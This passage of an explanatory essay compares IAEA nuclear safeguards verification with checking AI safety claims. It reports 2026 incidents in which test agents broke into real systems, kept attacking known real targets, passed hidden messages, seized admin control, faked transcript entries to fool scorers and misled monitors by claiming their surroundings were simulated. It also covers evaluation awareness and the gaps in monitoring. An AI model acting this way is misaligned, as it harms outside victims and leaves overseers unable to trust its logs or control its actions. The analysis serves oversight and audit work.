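This argument's weakness is that nobody knows G or L. A government that feels threatened may value a bomb very highly, and how much it loses if caught depends on how other governments respond. Detection may also come too late. If the containers stay empty and inspectors draw a new sample at each visit, a 50% chance of detection per visit becomes 87.5% over three visits, but by then the state may have its weapon. In a presentation at an IAEA conference, Krieger counts late detection as a success for the state.

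*Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* uses game theory to decide how to divide inspectors between two parties. It recommends concentrating on one party, chosen at random, if each extra hour of work adds more to the chance of detection than the last, and spreading the effort across both if each hour adds less. Container sampling fits the second case, because the first 67 containers give a 50% chance of detection and another 67 raise it only to about 76%.

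### A correct list can be incomplete

Safeguards inspectors call a state's declaration correct if the material on it is as described, and complete if nothing is missing from it. They can test correctness by sampling items from the declaration, but this can't test completeness because undeclared items are never in the sample. The same limit applies to any declaration of AI chips and training runs.

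Inspectors can test whether the list is complete only by comparing it with something else that hidden material would have affected. They did this in North Korea and South Africa in the early 1990s, with very different results.

### North Korea: plutonium and waste that did not match

North Korea submitted its first declaration on 4 May 1992. It reported separating a small quantity of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), its foreign minister had promised a visiting American delegation that the IAEA could see anything it liked, including sites not listed in the declaration.

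Separating plutonium from used fuel leaves radioactive waste. The make-up of both depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same operation should match. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) explains that inspectors sampled both and had found by July that the plutonium and waste matched neither each other nor the declared history of the fuel.

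In a Security Council briefing published by the IAEA (1993), Hans Blix, then head of the agency, compared the plutonium and the waste to "two gloves which don't match". The mismatch implied that other plutonium and other waste existed. The analyses also suggested that plutonium had been separated several times, not once, but they could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

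Sampling the listed material thus showed the inspectors that the list was probably incomplete. They could not have discovered this through statistics alone, and succeeded because two declared materials had a physical relationship that the government had failed to reproduce.

The IAEA had to locate the waste to find out how much plutonium was missing. Plutonium is easy to hide, but each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. The United States supplied satellite pictures of likely storage sites. In September 1992 IAEA officials visited two suspected locations and concluded that one had nothing to do with nuclear work. The other looked like a one-storey military building, but pictures taken during its construction showed a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. Other pictures showed workers covering a third site with earth and planting trees on it.

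On 9 February 1993 the IAEA formally requested a special inspection of these last two sites, its first such request for an undeclared location. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and objecting to the use of another country's intelligence. The second objection had some basis, since a hostile government might supply misleading pictures and one of the suspected sites had turned out to be harmless. But the IAEA's own samples had first raised its doubts, and visiting the sites was the obvious way to check the pictures.

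On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the IAEA's board found the country in breach of its agreement and declared that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. The inspectors had found the problem within a few months, but they could not force their way in or decide the consequences of the refusal. Nearly ten years later the IAEA still could not verify the 1992 declaration. As of September 2022, its inspectors had been shut out of the whole country since April 2009, according to a report quoted by Hiroshima for Peace.

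### South Africa: fifteen years of records

South Africa signed its safeguards agreement in September 1991 and declared its nuclear material the next month. The IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that the declaration was complete. This was difficult because South Africa had been enriching uranium outside safeguards since the 1970s, and investigators had to work out how much it could have made.

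An enrichment plant splits uranium into a product with more of the isotope uranium-235 and leftover depleted uranium with less. Apart from small losses, all the uranium-235 that enters the plant ends up in one of the two. If the recorded outputs contain too little uranium-235, someone may have hidden some of the product.

The IAEA's team calculated this balance and found an apparent discrepancy at each of the country's two enrichment plants. The discrepancies had an innocent explanation: the plants' managers had measured the depleted uranium poorly because it was worth little. At the pilot plant, which had made the weapons-grade material, those measurements were so uncertain that a calculation of the uranium-235 in the highly enriched product could be off by 256 kilograms. A significant quantity is 25 kilograms, so the balance alone could not have ruled out that enough uranium for several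 bombs was missing.

The team therefore compared the declared production with other evidence of the plant's work, including electricity use from 1980 onwards, equipment logs and registers of uranium going in and out. Safeguards agreements require operators to keep records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. There were too many to read in full, so the team checked a random sample for consistency and studied in detail the periods when output had fluctuated (a judgement sample). It also analysed many samples of the uranium itself.

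In September 1992 the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* reported that the team had found "no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete. Some questions remained open; for example, South Africa had withheld the shipping documents for certain uranium imports to protect its suppliers' identities.

Six months later, on 24 March 1993, South Africa's president announced that the country had built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. It had completed six and made the uranium core for a seventh. Workers had melted down the weapons' uranium and returned it to the state's nuclear corporation by 6 September 1991, ten days before the safeguards agreement took effect.

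The announcement was consistent with the earlier finding, because the list included the weapons' uranium. But the team had missed what the uranium had been used for. It had visited Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert, and found no evidence of nuclear tests there. None had taken place, but South Africa had prepared two shafts for them in the 1970s.

The team returned, and South Africa let it visit every site it asked to see. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the team examined many thousands of records from the pilot plant, estimated how much weapons-grade uranium the plant could have produced, and found the declared amount consistent with that estimate. It greatly reduced the discrepancy in the uranium balance. It also audited the transfers of weapons-grade uranium to and from the weapons builders and concluded that all of it had come back. Finally,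 it compared the weapons' construction logbooks with the dismantling lists and with identification numbers on surviving parts.

The evidence still had gaps. Officials had finished destroying most of the secret documents the day before the announcement, and nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the weapons programme. Most of the records also came from the organisations under investigation. But a forger would have had to keep fifteen years of production figures, power use and plant faults consistent with each other and with uranium inspectors could measure. That makes a large hidden stock unlikely, though the team could not exclude a small one. Heinonen (2014) notes in *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* that work on the low-enriched uranium continued after 1993.

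### The Additional Protocol

These two cases, together with Iraq's secret nuclear programme, led to the Additional Protocol, according to PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*. The IAEA found that existing agreements already allowed it to use satellite images and take environmental samples, such as swabs that pick up traces of nuclear material. But it needed new legal authority to get information about, and access to, a country's whole nuclear industry, from mines to waste. In May 1997 its board approved a model protocol, which states can add to their safeguards agreements.

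A state with a protocol must also declare nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. These declarations give inspectors more to compare with the material accounts. Inspectors can also visit undeclared locations to resolve doubts about whether the state's declarations are complete, usually with at least 24 hours' notice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. Some inspections within declared facilities require only two hours' notice.

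The IAEA reported that inspectors used these powers at three undeclared locations in Iran in 2019 and 2020 and found particles of man-made uranium at each. A day's notice may be too short to remove every trace. But inspectors still need a reason to choose a location, since random visits across a whole country would almost never find a hidden laboratory. They also need the government to let them in and to explain what they find.

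The IAEA reports separately how far it has verified that states' declarations are complete. During 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a protocol in force. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. For another 61, it could reach that conclusion only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material.

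## The AI test incidents of 2026: what developers' records failed to show

A safeguards inspector can draw his own sample and measure it with his own instruments, but outsiders checking an AI company's safety tests depend mostly on what the company recorded and is willing to show. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each disclosed that models under test had broken into the systems of outside organisations. In most of these cases the developer believed the test was cut off from the internet, and some of the break-ins went unnoticed for months.

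### The records and who can read them

A safety claim is a developer's statement about what a model can do, how it behaves, what safeguards it has or how any of these were checked. The public usually reads such claims in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests. The card is a summary, and the evidence is in the evaluation logs. When a model works as an agent, carrying out a task by itself on a computer, the log is a transcript of its written reasoning (its chain of thought), its commands and their results, and can be longer than a shelf of books.

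Developers also keep configuration documents, which list the safeguards in force during a test and the networks the test machine could reach. Training logs record the tasks a model practised on and the behaviour it was rewarded for. Outsiders seldom see either kind of record, and learn about them mainly when a developer volunteers information. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), for example, disclosed that some training runs had accidentally trained models on their chain of thought. The company tries to avoid this because a model might learn to hide its reasoning. A review that began in April had also flagged more than 10% of the company's training environments for faults.

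After something goes wrong, the developer may publish an incident report and chooses what to include in it. Outside testing firms keep their own records, much as contract laboratories do for drug companies.

### Tests with an open connection

Irregular runs cybersecurity tests for several AI developers. In a typical test, the model has to find secret information on a fictional company's computers. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its Claude models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but the machines were online. The models got into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular and wrote that neither company had known about the open connection.

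As at Millstone, the documents did not match the system they described. Trying the connection would have revealed the mismatch, but reading the prompt more carefully would not have. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. It also wants prompts to forbid the model from using the internet instead of saying that there is none. A prohibition still applies if somebody leaves a connection open.

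Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a break-in of its own, and found all three by the next day. The earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

OpenAI had a similar case. Willison (2026), a programmer who collects these incidents on his blog, quotes OpenAI's explanation that Irregular had mistakenly connected a test to the internet. The fictional target had the same name as a real domain, and the model broke into the real website. One of Anthropic's incidents also began with a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, so the two developers may have used the same test.

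Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported on 7 August that Meta's models had also compromised outside organisations during testing with Irregular, and that all three developers pointed to a misconfiguration. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had got into protected systems at three companies. A report quoted by Willison places those cases in May, during another of Irregular's tests, so the public learned of them about four months later.

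Irregular told Semafor that this had not been a "sandbox escape", meaning that no model had forced its way out of a sealed environment, and that there were no "current open issues". Its post-mortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, came out a week later. Johnson (2026), in *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, reported that the firm also defended internet access as necessary for testing a model's full abilities. Irregular explained in the post that it had timed publication so that it and some of the others involved could finish their own disclosures. The Record found nothing new in the post and no total number of incidents. Irregular may have owed its clients confidentiality about the details, but readers could have learned from a count alone whether to expect more cases, such as Google's, which became public the following month.

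### The case that the first review missed

Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran and generally had software review a sample of transcripts from the rest afterwards. It did not give the size of the sample. In July it reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into an outside system, four of them against the same organisation. A random sample of 1% would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a sample of 10% about a 47% chance. To have a 95% chance, Anthropic would have had to review about 55,000 transcripts. Using software to review transcripts makes it much more practical to check all of them.

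The July review still missed a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, the company had relied on an AI agent's search, which overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across the set, and the incident in it, in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

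In the first section's terms, the sampling frame was incomplete, so Anthropic could have reread all 141,006 transcripts without finding the January case. It found the case because it was preparing to show its records to someone else.

The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity.

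This is much better evidence than the July review, but Claude read fewer than 2% of the transcripts, and anything the first scan missed stayed unread. Finding the four known incidents again is only a small test of the method. A scan that catches half of all such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like when it designed the scan.

A false explanation in the transcript can also mislead an AI reviewer. In Anthropic's worst incident, the model Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, built on a Claude model, on the transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. When staff removed the chain of thought, the monitor flagged about half. The September search used a different procedure, so these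 figures are not that search's detection rate, but they suggest that an AI reviewer should see the actions at least once without the model's commentary.

### An explanation withdrawn

In July, Anthropic reported that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which the model itself behaves in ways its developer does not want. In September, Anthropic withdrew the claim about what Claude believed, which it had based only on what the models wrote.

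Anthropic staff had meanwhile rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. In its first report, in July, it had taken some comfort from a single run in which an unreleased model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. In most of the reruns, that model continued the attack.

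Anthropic had described milder forms of both behaviours in earlier system cards, but its pre-release tests had not revealed anything this serious. In a simulation of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The earlier tests had never combined mixed signals about whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution, so running them thousands more times would not have helped.

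A British case makes it harder to attribute all the incidents to open internet connections. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test, and the model tried to attack a real open-source software project. The institute reported this on 4 August. Both the institute and Anthropic published fuller reviews on 23 October, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The institute found that the model continued the attack even after being told that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

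### Warnings inside OpenAI

On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Four days later OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents, which had been taking a cybersecurity test. The test environment in this case had been sealed, but the agents got out through a flaw that nobody had known about.

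In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI lists several warnings it had received. During training in May, agents began leaving messages for each other in a shared software store. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent doing this and saw forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alert led responders to a test in which agents were misusing the store, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After an outage on 4 July, responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of the store. They closed the weaknesses they had found, and testing resumed on 7 July, although the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the messages meant. Agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

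Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The logs were good enough to produce warnings three times before the attack. OpenAI needed someone who knew about all three warnings and had the authority to keep the tests shut down, which a larger sample of logs would not have provided.

The company also had relevant evidence in its training logs. It had concentrated its chain-of-thought monitoring on the coding agents its staff used, and had monitored research runs less closely. After the attack, it reviewed millions of past training and test runs and found that agents had probed off-limits infrastructure increasingly often during one of the training runs behind the main model involved. The review may not have covered every run, so it can show that the behaviour occurred more reliably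 than it can show where it did not.

Another incident, in June, involved access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not learn of it until August. The table compares the delays where the dates are known.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, earliest of the three July disclosures | April | 24 July | About 3 to 4 months |
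| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | About 6 to 8 months |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 7 to 9 days |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | June | August | About 1 to 3 months |

The delay was shortest in the case where the victim detected and announced the intrusion. OpenAI's own alert on 19 July concerned its internal systems, and OpenAI connected it to the intrusion by comparing its findings with Hugging Face's evidence.

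### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' behaviour: two members of METR's staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They published their results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They took no payment and spent six days on OpenAI's premises instead of the planned two. OpenAI set the dates under review, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators wrote that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

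They received about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought and about 1.2 million entries from the place where the agents had exchanged messages. They spoke at some length with nine researchers, but could not run the main model themselves or search OpenAI's systems directly.

OpenAI, the company under investigation, selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they were a judgement sample. For the last visit it added 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, which it found with a simple text search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators revised their report substantially after each of the two extra visits, which suggests that the first selection and the first two days had not been enough.

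The investigators also tested whether the final set was complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. If they traced all 100, they could be 95% confident that the set covered at least 97%. This is a good use of a small random sample, because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. The test could not detect agents that communicated only by other routes, although the investigators thought those routes carried little of the traffic.

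About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and were looking for another way to get a passing score. OpenAI did not examine the transcripts when scoring, so an agent could have passed by submitting an improperly obtained answer. Anyone who saw only the scores would have counted this as a success.

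Some agents also altered the records. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained commands or results that an agent had faked. The examples Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious trials, but they could not rule out that they had missed subtler ones or that an agent had succeeded in deleting part of its log. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, though it may have meant a different copy of the logs. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so the apparent disagreement remains unresolved.

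The investigators had far too much material to read themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the analysis, and about 5% of the agents in the attack had been copies of the same model. The investigators caught it making errors and too readily adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. They saw no sign that it had lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed. There was a similar difficulty at Byron, where contractors' staff repeated their own colleagues' inspections, but an outside expert could at least look at a weld.

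The agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's remedies would work, and the investigators did not examine these questions. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should cover such matters and accepts that it could take weeks or months. METR's agreement with Anthropic is closer to a full investigation. It runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. METR also tests models itself, and it reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking anyone (METR, 2026).

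### Error or deception

None of these accounts shows a developer falsifying a safety record. Anthropic cites a misunderstanding with a contractor and too much reliance on a single layer of protection. OpenAI cites an unknown flaw in its software and early signals that it recognises in hindsight. The developers did publish statements that turned out to be wrong. One was Anthropic's account of what its models believed, but Anthropic corrected it openly and gave its reasons.

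Most of this evidence comes from the developers, and a company that had forged its logs would probably not announce it. Still, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident that showed its first review was incomplete, which is some evidence of good faith.

The only falsified records in these cases are the transcripts that agents altered at OpenAI. As far as the investigators could tell from the agents' reasoning, the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not a human reader. Even so, an honest developer could now hand a regulator a false log without knowing it, much as a device maker can pass on results that its laboratory invented. A reviewer could compare the transcript with a log that the agent cannot reach, such as a record of network traffic kept on another machine.

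## How much of an AI safety claim can be checked in full

A reviewer with accurate logs can establish what happened in a particular test. Developers make broader claims, which a reviewer can verify in full only if someone can list everything the claims cover.

Many claims are about the developer's process. A developer may say that its staff ran every planned test, that a filter was on throughout, or that it deployed the same weights it had tested. (Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model responds.) The tests, hours of operation and servers are finite in number, so a checker with enough access could examine every one.

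Claims about a model's behaviour cover every input someone might give it. Suppose a model reads text as fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 10^500 possible inputs of just 100 fragments, so a checker can only try a sample.

Anthropic's system cards from 2026 contain examples of each. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports scores on BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, where it may also come across leaked answers. Anthropic used software to look for such cases, and an improved version found three that the original had missed. The company marked those answers wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. It re-verified only the best-scoring single-agent set-up. The claim that no counted answer came from a leak covers a finite set (roughly 1,250 problems, judging by the change in the score), but the original software still missed some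 leaks.

According to the July card for Claude Opus 5, the model "maintained high harmless response rates on single-turn harmful requests". Anthropic measured this on test prompts, but the public needs to know how the model will respond to prompts that users have not written yet. A developer could limit such a claim to past conversations, such as those logged last month, so that a checker could read them all. But the checker still could not be certain how the model would respond next month.

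### Three million clean trials

The formula that US food inspectors use for violations also works for a model that fails with probability p on each independent trial. Setting the chance of n clean trials equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the clean result leaves open at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To support a claim of under one failure in a million, a developer needs about three million clean trials. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 4.7 million in total. At a rate of one failure in a million, a service that answers 100 million requests a day would still produce 100 failures a day.

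The same arithmetic limits claims that a model cannot do something. The research group Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. For *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), Epoch randomly chose ten problems that GPT-5 had failed 32 times and gave the model 100 more attempts at each. It solved none of them. For any one problem, 132 failures rule out a success rate above about 2.2%. Epoch gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model would solve it about once in 1,024 attempts, so it would fail 132 times in a row about 88% of the time. If the task were dangerous, a user who kept trying could eventually get the model to complete it.

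### When a clean result proves less

Trials are often not independent. Suppose a developer writes 3,000 prompts and runs each one 1,000 times. If the outcome depends entirely on the prompt, the repetitions add no information, and the three million trials establish a bound of only one in 1,000. Statisticians allow for partial similarity by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. If ρ is 0.1, the three million trials count as about 30,000 independent ones, and the bound is about one in 10,000. Ericksen raised the same objection at Byron, saying the company's analysis had ignored clustering in the inspectors' errors.

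The bound also applies only to use that resembles the test. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the company's chat website, where safety instructions precede each conversation, than when developers connected to it without such instructions. A failure rate measured on the website therefore doesn't carry over to other products. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argues that outsiders who see only a model's inputs and outputs cannot capture its full range of behaviour, partly because that behaviour varies with context.

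Hostile users are a further difficulty because they don't pick their prompts at random. If one prompt in a million gets past a safeguard, they can search for it and share it. Random sampling works against a dishonest operator in nuclear safeguards because the inspector chooses which container to open, whereas hostile users of a public AI model choose the inputs themselves.

### Models that recognise a test

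A model may also behave differently when it recognises that someone is testing it. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, September 2026) measured it in 12 models, using 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions about where it came from. Li and colleagues chose each model's questions from a list of 20, after trying them on a fifth of the transcripts.

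Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested scored highest.

Chats made up about 76% of the test transcripts but only 56% of the real ones, which may have helped the models a little. A model that called every chat a test and every agent task real would score about 0.60. Li and colleagues also found that a fixed set of questions lowered some scores by up to 0.08, and that models judged real transcripts differently depending on which model had written them. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble any developer's actual traffic.

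The benchmark measures whether a model can recognise a test when someone asks. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what the model would notice without being asked. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they did not test.

Anthropic's system cards offer evidence on what models notice without being asked. In May 2026 Anthropic reported "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.8, with only modest effects on its behaviour. In June it found that Claude Sonnet 5 expressed such awareness significantly more than earlier models. The same month, in *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic noted that Mythos 5 did not always put this awareness into words, so counting its remarks about tests underestimates how often it is aware. The measurements can also conflict. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's card, notes that awareness had risen by one measure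 but not by a second, and that Anthropic believed the second measure was wrong.

Researchers can also look in a model's internal activity for signs that it is aware of being tested, and suppress them. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes a finding that doing this made that model modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions but changed its other behaviour little. Anthropic considered two explanations. The ordinary tests might make the model look somewhat safer than it is, or the model might use its suspicion of a test to recognise misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real criminal.

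*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, reports that the model recognised about 29% of tests as tests, based on a measurement of its internal activity, and suggests treating the other 71% as more reliable. If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the unrecognised tests provide evidence. Three million clean trials would then count as about 2.1 million, and the bound on the failure rate would rise only from 1 to 1.4 in a million. But that is too optimistic if the model recognises the most extreme scenarios most easily, because those are often the ones that matter for safety. If it recognised all of them, more trials of the same type would not help.

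### Two checks of the tests themselves

A test can also mark correct answers as wrong. In 2026 OpenAI and Epoch AI each looked for such errors in a well-known benchmark, a standard set of test problems.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model writes a fix, and hidden tests determine whether it works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 cases the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, and in 26 they checked for features that the problem description didn't mention.

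Epoch AI's review covered all of FrontierMath. On 11 May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check the results. By 12 June, Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

| | SWE-bench Verified | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the benchmark | 500 | 350 |
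| Problems under review | 138 that o3 often failed | All |
| Problems with errors | 82 | 147 |
| Share of the reviewed problems | 59.4% | 42% |
| Minimum share of the whole benchmark | 16.4% | 42% |

OpenAI's audit shows that at least 82 of the 500 problems are faulty. The 362 problems it did not examine could have a higher or lower rate of faults. They probably have fewer tests that reject correct solutions, since models solve them more often. But a test can also accept a wrong solution, and auditors who look only at problems that models fail are unlikely to find such tests.

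The audit does help in interpreting scores near the top of the scale. If nobody can solve the 82 faulty problems without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it is 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which suggested that it had seen the answers in training. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem in the benchmark. All three reproduced the original fix or exact wording for some problems. This is good evidence that they had seen those problems, but a model that failed to recite an answer might still have been trained on it.

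Epoch's figure applies to the whole benchmark and is a minimum, because the reviewers may have missed errors. It does not mean that 42% of any model's results were wrong, because an error in the answer key does not change the result for a model that could not have solved the problem anyway.

An earlier check of FrontierMath had found far fewer errors. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about one problem in 20. If 42% of the problems were faulty at the time, the reviewers caught only about one in eight of them. The comparison is rough, because the benchmark changed in between and Epoch may have used a broader definition of an error in 2026. Still, it shows how misleading a random sample can be when reviewers miss most of the faults. SWE-bench Verified had a similar history, since three experts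 had reviewed every problem before its release.

Test errors that count correct answers as failures are a particular problem for safety because they can lead a developer to conclude wrongly that a model lacks a dangerous skill. The risk is practical, since OpenAI tracks progress in autonomous programming as part of its safety framework. Replacing the benchmark does not necessarily help. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February but later found serious flaws in about 30% of its 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*.

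In some areas, software can check each answer completely. The benchmark in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath* requires proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets software verify every step. People must still check that the Lean version of a problem matches what the mathematicians meant. Of the 68 problems, 50 came from an existing Google collection, and an AI system translated the other 18 into Lean.

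### Running the tests again

An outsider can repeat many tests with ordinary access to a model, though this takes computing and staff time, and the result depends heavily on the set-up. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* compares two scores for OpenAI's o3-mini model at its high setting. OpenAI reported that the model solved over 32% of FrontierMath when prompted to use a programming tool, while Epoch AI measured 11% with its own software. Both scores could be correct. In a later comparison, Epoch AI raised GPT-5's score from 25% to 29% by letting it process ten times as much text. A low score on a test of a dangerous skill is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the skill, unless the testers worked hard to bring it out.

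Someone who repeats a test must also trust the questions and the answer key, and must know which model is responding. The AI Assurance Levels, a scale proposed in January 2026, grade audits partly by how much the auditor must take on trust.

Deeper access to a model reduces how much testers must take on trust. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study supported by Google, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) distinguish between black-box access, where testers see only inputs and outputs, grey-box access to some internal activity, and white-box access to the weights and development records. They warn that deeper access could expose a model to theft or tampering. Developers therefore restrict access, which leaves testers without information they need. Testers with only black-box access, for example, cannot measure evaluation awareness from a model's internal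 activity.

### Reading every log

An automated reviewer makes mistakes, so its findings need checking. In the multi-agent BrowseComp set-up, Anthropic's improved software flagged 11 answers that might have come from leaks. When the company blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the agents still solved eight.

A developer can test an automated reviewer by having people read a random sample of the transcripts it cleared. If they read 300 and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the cleared transcripts contain a fault. At half a day per transcript, the reading would take one person about seven months.

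Random sampling is a good test for common faults but a poor one for rare incidents. A random sample of 300 from the runs that Anthropic reviewed in July would have had only about a 1.3% chance of including any of the six break-ins. To measure how well a reviewer recognises rare incidents, staff can plant known examples among the transcripts. If the reviewer finds all 59 planted examples, staff can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of similar cases. However, real incidents may be harder to recognise than planted ones.

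A second automated reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* points out that Anthropic's automated evaluators come largely from the same model family, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. Human readers are therefore worth using, even if they can read very little of the material.

### Sealing the log

Reviewers need to know that nobody has altered the logs, and a tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. For each entry, software computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. Each entry also includes the hash of the one before it, so changing an old entry changes every hash after it. If the developer sends the latest hash to a regulator every day, it cannot rewrite earlier entries without being detected. The hashes take up little storage. A common type is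 32 bytes long, so one for each of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched in 2026 would need about 15 gigabytes.

At OpenAI in 2026, it remained unclear whether the transcripts that agents had altered matched the logs that graders and monitors saw. Comparing their hashes would have settled this.

But a hash protects only what the software recorded. If an agent fakes a result before the software records it, the hash will protect the false result. Sealing the contractor's reports at Hamaoka would not have added to them the seismic waves that staff had rejected. The checker must therefore trust the program that writes the log, and the developer has to keep it out of the agents' reach.

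### Matching the tested model to the deployed one

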